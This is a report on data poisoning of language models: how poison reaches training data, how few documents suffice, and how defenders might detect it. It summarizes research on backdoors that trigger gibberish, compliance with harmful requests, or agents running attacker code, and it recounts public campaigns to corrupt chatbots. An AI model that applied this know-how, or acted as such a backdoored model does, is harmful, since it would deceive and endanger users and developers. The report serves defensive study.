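# Detecting Subtle Data Poisoning in the Training Data of Language Models

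## What is data poisoning, and how does poison reach the training data?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker only needs control over some of the data, not access to the model, the developer's machines or the training code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also defines the attack by control over some of the data in its catalogue of threats to machine learning.

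Language models are a large target for poisoning because of how they learn. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it from the web. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is more than any staff could read. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often made up of instructions paired with good responses. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or fits an assistant to a particular job. People can read a fine-tuning dataset, at least in part, but each example makes up a larger share of the data.

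Suppose a tea company called Marrowby wants chatbots to recommend its tea. Its agent publishes a few hundred web articles about lighthouses, and in each one someone drinks Marrowby and enjoys it. A developer's crawler collects the articles, and the developer trains a model on them. When asked about tea, the model recommends the usual brands, but it recommends Marrowby if the question mentions a lighthouse. A planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue is called a backdoor, and the cue, here the mention of a lighthouse, is its trigger.

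To measure the attack, a tester might ask the model 200 questions that mention both tea and a lighthouse. If Marrowby turns up in 150 of the answers, the attack success rate (the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears) is 75%. The tester would then ask the same questions without the lighthouse. If Marrowby still turns up 150 times, the model favours the brand with or without the lighthouse, so there is no backdoor.

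Each of those articles would fit in a travel magazine, and an editor who checked them one at a time would find no reason to remove any.

### What the attacker wants

A backdoor suits an attacker who wants the model to pass its tests, since testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it. Other aims need no trigger. Marrowby's agent might want the model to learn a false claim, such as that the firm supplied tea to Nelson's fleet, and repeat it to anyone who asks. Or the agent might settle for bias, so that the model ranks Marrowby above its rivals without stating anything false. Bias is harder to prove than a false claim, because no single answer is enough to show it.

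More seriously, poison can partly undo a model's training to refuse some requests, either for all users or only for those who know a trigger. NIST notes that a planted word or phrase can act as a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse overall, which seems to take a lot of poison. *Train in Vain* (2026) looked at how the owners of code datasets might spoil them for anyone who trains on them without permission. Performance on programming tasks fell clearly below the baseline once poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and it fell further at 50% and 100%. The rival methods generally had little effect unless they altered the entire dataset, and in some settings models trained on their output outperformed the model trained on clean data.

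### Contamination, prompt injection and search

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike accidental contamination. Training corpora contain plenty of false, slanted and broken text, such as old advertisements, jokes and bad code, that nobody put there to influence a model. If Marrowby had merely run a good newspaper campaign and a crawler had collected the coverage, the model might favour the brand just as strongly, but that would not be poisoning. A filter cannot detect intent, so it has to treat both kinds of text alike. The difference appears later, when an attacker changes the poisoned text to get past the filter.

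Prompt injection happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as an email it has to summarise, and the model follows them. NIST distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In poisoning this is training data, while in indirect prompt injection it is documents or web pages that the model takes in at run time.

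Much of the reporting on poisoning also fails to distinguish poisoned training data from false pages that chatbots find through web search. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a false page among the results can produce a false answer even if it contains no hidden instruction and was never used in training. The security writer Bruce Schneier relayed a likely example in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A technology journalist spent 20 minutes on a web page that invented a hot-dog-eating championship and ranked its own author first, and less than 24 hours later leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Schneier's title attributes this to training data, but live search is the likelier explanation because developers do not retrain their main models overnight.

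The remedies also differ. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points out that an operator can block an offending site when the chatbot searches. There is no equally easy way to remove text that a model has already learned.

### The ways in

The simplest way for an attacker to get poison into training data is to publish it on the open web. Anyone can publish a page, and Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies many training corpora, collects roughly 2 billion pieces of content in each release without checking who wrote them or why. Attackers can also post in forums and comment sections on sites more reputable than their own, and some of that text remains after the data is cleaned. But the crawler may never visit a page, or may fail to save its text. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had indexed many sites of Glassbridge, a network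 of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names. The archive had saved no article text from the pages the lab checked, because those pages load their text with a script that the crawler does not run.

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could get poisoned data into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this that depend much less on chance.

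The first uses expired domains. Many large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. When a domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it, while the list stays the same. The team estimated the cost of this attack for ten datasets, mostly of images with captions. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images, and earlier attacks on image models had succeeded with that share or less. To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought some of the expired domains, served no content from them and logged the requests. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

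The other route is through editable sources such as Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism there quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that well-timed malicious edits could end up in 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They did not expect anyone to reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans offenders.

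Part of this has since changed. Six of the ten datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects harmless changes, because resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For Wikipedia, the team proposed delaying each snapshot to give editors time to revert vandalism. It estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

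Neither fix works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors. An editable source can also pass along material from elsewhere. For example, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) described Wikipedia contributors citing a network of pro-Kremlin sites.

Developers also copy data from one another. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people seldom downloaded the largest image collections whole, but that smaller datasets took nearly all their images from them. Poison in a large collection would therefore pass to the smaller datasets, whose users might never check the original collection. Text datasets on public sharing sites have the same weakness when one project builds on another's files.

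Poison can enter through crowdsourced data during fine-tuning. NIST points out that developers may collect instructions and responses, or judgements about which of two answers is better, from many people. A contributor who wants to bias the model can write slanted examples or vote for slanted answers, and these contributions look like everyone else's.

A growing share of fine-tuning data comes from other models, because a strong model can write thousands of examples for much less than people would charge. Anyone who controls that model, or the material it works from, can influence the examples. The text is fluent and tidy even when its purpose is malicious. Its provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it, often goes back no further than the model's name.

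### When the uploader is the attacker

Poison can also enter through a fine-tuning service, where customers upload a dataset and the provider trains a version of its own model on it. The attacker here may be the customer, whereas on the other routes it is an outsider trying to spoil data the developer wants clean. For instance, someone who wants a model without refusals may upload examples chosen to remove its refusals. NIST treats access to a public fine-tuning interface as a form of control over the model itself, separate from control over training data, and lists the removal of refusals by fine-tuning as a distinct attack.

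This removes much of what a defender could otherwise rely on. An outsider who poisons a web crawl controls a tiny share of the data and may never learn whether the attack worked. The uploader controls every example, can test the resulting model, and can upload a revised file. Asking where the data came from helps little, because the suspect supplies the answer. The provider also cannot presume guilt, because an honest customer may upload a dataset that somebody else poisoned, and the two cases look alike to the provider.

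### Attempts on record

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison training data, and found almost none. In one dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, but the new owner was a speculator serving advertisements. They found nothing in LAION-400M. Since then, several groups have tried to influence AI systems through the text they publish, some of them openly.

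Poison Fountain, a web service that generates harmful training text, went public in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to plant links to it for AI companies' crawlers to follow. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated wish "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that its members work for major US AI companies rests on an anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. The same source described the poison as code with logic errors and other bugs, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study that collected the service's output to run it through data filters, describes most of the text as technical documentation. The study used three published research attacks as its poison of known effect.

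Poison Fountain supplies poisoned data and publicly calls on people to spread it, but there are no public figures for how much has reached a training corpus, and nobody has shown an effect on a trained model. The project was inspired by an October 2025 Anthropic paper, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a repost of The Register's story. That paper found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor, which leaves a gap in the project's reasoning because Poison Fountain aims to cause general damage. The 10% threshold in *Train in Vain* is more relevant to that aim, even though it comes from fine-tuning and not from pre-training.

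The Reddit community r/poisonAI also dates from January 2026. It had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Its members post absurd false stories in the hope that models will treat them as fact. They are part of a wider protest movement that aims to make future systems less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The community's best-documented success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist showed users the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on another website next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

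AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes this as a language model absorbing the falsehood, but DuckDuckGo's help pages suggest that the answer came from a web search. Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. No one has traced a change in a trained model to the group. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because the content "is clearly satire".

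The Pravda network is a far larger operation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. Chatbots repeated its narratives about a third of the time. The Alliance says the text goes into the chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), refers to "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found it through search.

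*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found much lower rates. In April 2025 its authors put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. The references came almost entirely from narrow questions about stories that no reputable outlet had covered, and the authors blame that shortage of good sources more than any manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The study was small, and because all four chatbots were tied to web search, it cannot separate what a model had learned from what it looked up. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in Euronews that Google's Gemini and other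 chatbots had cited a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions, but that report cannot separate the two either.

DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To test whether such text reaches a model, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without assistant training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The test could not cover Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The model reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site of another Russian influence operation,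 although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

DFRLab's test supports the claim that state-media text got through Meta's filters and that the model memorised at least one article. The model's completion of a known text does not show whether it would assert the article's claims to a user who asked about the laboratories. The test therefore does not establish DFRLab's broader conclusions that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models.

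## How little poison is enough, and does later training remove it?

DFRLab's count of roughly 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl is hard to interpret without knowing how much poison it takes to change a model. Defenders also need that figure to work out what recall, or share of poisoned examples caught, their filters must reach. Suppose Marrowby's agent gets 1,000 articles into a corpus, and 250 are enough to plant the backdoor. The developer's filter must then catch more than 750 of them, a recall above 75%. If the agent gets 10,000 articles in, the filter needs a recall above 97.5%.

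If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data instead of a fixed number of documents, the attack gets harder as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a share of 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 150,000 articles of 1,700 tokens each. An agent with 10,000 articles would fail even if the developer had no filter. Until late 2025, research on poisoning in pre-training generally assumed that attackers needed a fixed share.

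### From a share of the data to a number of documents

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to plant poison in pre-training and check whether it survived the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data chosen for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat a prompt that might hold private material, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards one product, or one false answer, whenever a user asked for a comparison.

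All of these except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect after the fine-tuning. The gibberish attack was the most reliable, and some models produced gibberish on every test prompt that contained the trigger. The team then reduced the amount of poison for that attack alone, and it still worked at 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the percentage and the absolute amount of poison always changed together, and the experiments could not show which of them mattered.

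*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which inspired Poison Fountain, separated the two. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much data, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

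The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The team measured it by comparing the perplexity of each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

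The backdoor's effect was similar but not identical across model sizes. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that, with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last and ended with the weakest effect. With 500, the curves for the four sizes largely overlap.

One possible reason the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant is that two effects cancel out. A larger model is trained on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The runs with half and double the data test dilution separately, because the model's size stays the same. In those runs, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came with them. Dilution therefore seems to matter little, at least over a fourfold range.

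The result also held for a different behaviour. The team continued training a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

If this pattern holds, a larger corpus does not justify a lower recall. A filter would have prevented the gibberish backdoor if it left no more than 100 poisoned documents in the training data. That requires a recall of at least 90% if there are 1,000 poisoned documents and 99% if there are 10,000. These targets apply only to that behaviour and that training recipe.

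### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples including 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all those without it.

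They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples make up 5% of the smaller dataset and 0.05% of the larger one. The team fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. It implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

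The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. So no single threshold applies to every model.

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show a pre-training backdoor surviving realistic safety training. They also tested only a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more poison. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not continue in models larger than 13 billion parameters, and that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass a model's safety training than to make the model produce gibberish.

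Anthropic also argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, an attacker's main difficulty was always getting a chosen page into the training data, and anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. But the number of separate documents may matter as well as the amount of text. The experiments did not compare one long page with many short ones, and in the Pythia runs the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed tightly together.

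### A more harmful behaviour needs far more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor targeted agents, which are systems that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. It made the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The team trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: fine-tuning on example responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for completing tasks that a program could check.

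In the most successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could easily appear in a user's request. The team ran each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one attempt contained the command. They trained every model three times to see how much the results varied.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Success on a single attempt |
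|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who can wait, since many users may set off the trigger and one success may be enough. It also makes rare behaviour look common. The smallest model issued the command in only 0.7% of individual attempts, but at least once on 13.1% of the prompts. The choice of measure makes less difference for the largest model, because about half of its individual attempts succeeded.

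Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. After the later training, none of the poisoned agents issued the command on a standard set of command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from other test prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor either. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Poison written as ordinary prose also worked better than poison that imitated chat transcripts, so a developer cannot rely on filtering out transcripts.

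However, the dose was large. Judging by the document lengths in the team's other runs, 0.1% of this corpus is about 500,000 documents. The team tried smaller doses mainly with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which was much weaker to begin with. In a single series of runs on the largest model, success with that trigger fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at 0.01% of the data and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The difference between the two lowest doses is probably noise, since the lower one appeared to work slightly better with a twentieth of the poison. The 1.4%, from 2,500 documents, is small but above the 0% that the team measured without the trigger. It isn't comparable to the 92.7% in the table, which is for the ordinary-text trigger.

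The attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes with 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish. Length may be part of the reason, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens and the gibberish ones about 1,700. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones, and they had almost no effect. It seems more likely that the behaviour is harder to learn, and it also had to last through three further stages of training. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of documents needed for one simple behaviour, measured immediately after pre-training.

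### What clean training removes

The later training did not remove the backdoor from the largest of these agents. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the fine-tuning on example responses, 91.3% after the training on pairs and 92.7% after the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning had raised it from an average of 30.2% straight after pre-training, when individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low average to the model not yet having learned the chat format. A developer who tested the model only at that point could easily have judged it clean.

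By contrast, models with Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers after safety training, although the trigger often still made their answers break down into nonsense. Souly and colleagues tested a small imitation of safety training on models that switched to German after a trigger. They taught the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

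These results are consistent with each other if clean training works best against behaviour that it directly contradicts. Safety training shows a model harmful requests followed by refusals, which contradicts a planted habit of complying. The agents' clean training contained nothing that contradicted the link between the trigger and the command. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that clean data can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what the poison taught it. If so, safety training is unlikely to stop a model from recommending Marrowby tea whenever someone mentions a lighthouse, because nobody would think to write examples against it.

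Training on unrelated clean data can also weaken a backdoor, but it takes a lot of data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell nearly to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Clean pre-training data worked more slowly. The team trained Pythia on just five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run, then on clean text until the run ended, and the backdoor weakened but did not disappear. In another test, backdoors from three mixtures of poison all began with success rates close to 100% but faded at different speeds, and the team could not explain why.

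Developers cannot count on later training to weaken the poison's effect, because poison from a web crawl is likely to be scattered through the corpus, and the model may keep training on it until pre-training ends. In the fine-tuning experiments, scattered poison was more effective than poison placed at the start.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

The table above suggests that they are, and Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable as their own. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had earlier found that 100 poisoned examples caused a model with 3 billion parameters to misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

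In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour and political bias in the poisoned examples. They also tended to learn more of a backdoor that produced insecure code, but that trend was not statistically significant. In one family, Gemma 2, larger models were less affected, though the team points out that the smallest Gemma 2 model may simply have been unusually easy to poison.

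Other results do not fit this trend. Souly and colleagues found hardly any difference between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters when the number of poisoned documents was the same. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat private prompts, but saw no clear pattern with size in their other attacks. Bowen and colleagues report that in another experiment from the 2023 study, the largest model was less susceptible than the smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after clean fine-tuning.

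Even the agent experiments are less consistent than the table suggests. In single runs with the rare-string trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, after all the training, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. The larger models also had more clean data, so these results don't separate the effects of model size, dilution and chance.

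Several design differences could explain the conflict. The models in the table all trained on the same corpus with the same poison, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents constant but gave larger models more clean text. The additional clean text could have hidden some extra sensitivity in the larger models, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because dilution had little effect in their own tests.

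The planted behaviour probably matters more. Even a small model can produce gibberish, so the smallest models had no disadvantage there. Issuing a correct command in the middle of a task takes more skill, so larger models may seem more vulnerable partly because they are more capable. Because a planted brand preference has no trigger, clean fine-tuning can act on it through ordinary conversations. When a behaviour does have a trigger, fine-tuning may never change it if the clean data doesn't contain that trigger.

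Differences in how far each model has been trained could also distort the comparison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage poison does to a model's general performance depends on training progress as well as model size. It is not known whether this also holds for backdoors. If it does, the agent results are harder to interpret, because the smallest model had about 167 tokens of training data per parameter and the largest had 25.

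On this evidence, developers should not assume that a larger model will be safer, but larger models are not consistently more vulnerable either. The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that went through a full course of later training had 7 billion. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model of commercial size.

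## What do the subtle signs of poisoning look like?

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so a defender may have to find a tiny amount of text in an enormous corpus. If that text contains no suspicious words, the remaining signs are faint. Some appear in a single training example, such as a false claim or a security flaw in working code. Others appear only when the defender compares many examples or checks the records of their origin. All of these signs also occur in honest data, so they justify a closer look but do not prove poisoning.

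### False claims in good prose

The only flaw in a fluent false claim is that it is untrue. For example, a reader needs to know some naval history to object to an article stating that Marrowby supplied tea to Nelson's fleet.

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested how such text affects a model's medical answers. They added false medical articles written by AI to The Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical literature and web text. Tangermann quotes the main result in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. When the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate.

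Both the effect and the statistical evidence for it are modest. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a rise at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison did nothing. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. Still, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the poisoning.

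The team also built a check based on a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the check had a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so these figures imply that about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful.

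However, this check screened the model's outputs, not its training data, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work. It could stop a false answer from reaching a patient, but it would not tell a developer which articles to remove. The same method might work on training text, though perhaps less well, because web pages contain old medical advice, findings too recent for the database, and false claims that the writer quotes in order to refute them.

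A false claim can have an innocent explanation. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that inaccurate or outdated information online can bias a model just as deliberate misinformation can.

A claim can also be misleading when most of it is true. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported taking legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen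 of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across the three training runs.

Checking the numbers in the posts would not have been enough. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the correct count of 24 in the training text but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the model still generated the claim that there had been arson arrests.

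Their other experiments help explain why benchmark scores reveal so little. Training a model on a false fact about a capital city lowered its accuracy on a general test of 14,042 questions by 4.39 percentage points. The same training with the true fact lowered accuracy by nearly as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance. A developer who noticed the drop would have had no reason to suspect poison, because the additional training had caused almost all of it.

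*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) also found that continued pre-training on plausible misinformation could replace specific facts without lowering overall performance, although commonsense reasoning got worse. The doses were far larger than Alber's. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers switched from the correct fact to the false one.

### Code that works but is unsafe

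Code can match its description and still be insecure. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested whether Semgrep, a scanner that compares code with a list of known unsafe patterns, could find such code in a training set. The set had 1,200 examples, each a short description paired with Python code. To poison an example, Improta kept the description and replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job, without adding a trigger.

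| Poisoned examples out of 1,200 | Caught | Missed | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 30% |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 | 54% |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 | 80% |

Precision rose mainly because there were more poisoned examples to find. Recall rose only slightly, from 58% with 60 poisoned examples to 62% with 240. Two methods that look for outliers in a trained model's internal activity did worse than the scanner.

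False alarms fell from 91 to 38 because the 240 poisoned examples each replaced a secure one, and the scanner had wrongly flagged 53 of those secure examples. That is 22% of them, compared with 4% of the other 960. The scanner probably caught some of the poisoned examples only because it flags that kind of task whether or not the code is secure.

Insecure code in training data may be innocent, because programmers write a lot of it by accident. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano et al., 2025) ran Semgrep on 4.4 million ordinary Python functions and found quality issues in 4.98% of them, though not all of these concerned security. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) used a different scanner that looks only for security problems, and it flagged 6,965 of 113,811 functions, or about 6%, some of them wrongly. At similar rates, a few hundred poisoned functions in a collection of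 a million would be hidden among tens of thousands of innocent functions that a scanner would also flag.

But a developer has good reason to remove insecure code whoever wrote it, so intent matters less here than it does for prose. Improta and colleagues removed the flagged functions and those with syntax errors, then trained a second model on the rest. Only 2.16% of the second model's output had quality issues, compared with 5.85% of the first model's, and its code was about as likely to be correct.

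A scanner's list of patterns also covers only the forms of a flaw that somebody has already described. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which disguised flaws got past scanners, language models and human reviewers. The paper's tool, CodeScan, examines the finished model instead of its training data. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies ordinary coding prompts. CodeScan then looks for code structures that recur in the model's answers and asks a language model whether they contain the flaw. Its accuracy was above 97% on 117 models. A developer would learn that a model was poisoned, but not which training examples poisoned it.

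Backdoors in code can be more visible, because the trigger may be a fragment that does not belong. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) describes a method that looks for such fragments. It trains a small language model on a few clean pieces of code, then measures how much each token in the suspect data makes the code less predictable to that model. The method outperformed four others across 20 test scenarios. It would probably help less with examples like Improta's, which contain no trigger.

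Flaws are even harder to see in hardware designs. Engineers describe circuits in code, and a hardware Trojan is a hidden part of a circuit that does something harmful under a rare condition. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data made up of written requests paired with circuit code. It turns each circuit into a graph of how data moves through it, and a classifier rejects graphs that resemble known Trojans. SafeTune also scores each request for risk, rewrites it in several ways and keeps the version with the lowest score.

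The paper gives no recall, precision or false positive rate for either part of the filter. It measures the result by attack success rate, which the filter barely lowered, from 94% to 91% for one model and from 96% to 94% for the other. With only 125 test prompts, differences of two or three points could be chance. Rewording users' requests at run time, without filtering, lowered the rates to 37% and 40%, and using both defences lowered them to 33% and 37%.

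The filter presumably left enough poisoned examples to teach the backdoor, but we can't know how many without a recall figure. The test should have favored the filter, because all the Trojan examples were variants of the same 70 designs. The risk score may also share the weaknesses of a keyword filter, since the team trained it on labels based partly on keyword counts. Logic that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs can also be innocent, since legitimate chips use it for test modes and error handling.

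### Mismatched responses and odd characters

In fine-tuning data, an instruction and its response can each look normal while the pairing is strange. For example, someone asks when a lighthouse was built, and the response gives the date and then praises Marrowby tea. In the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, someone asks a question in English and gets an answer in German.

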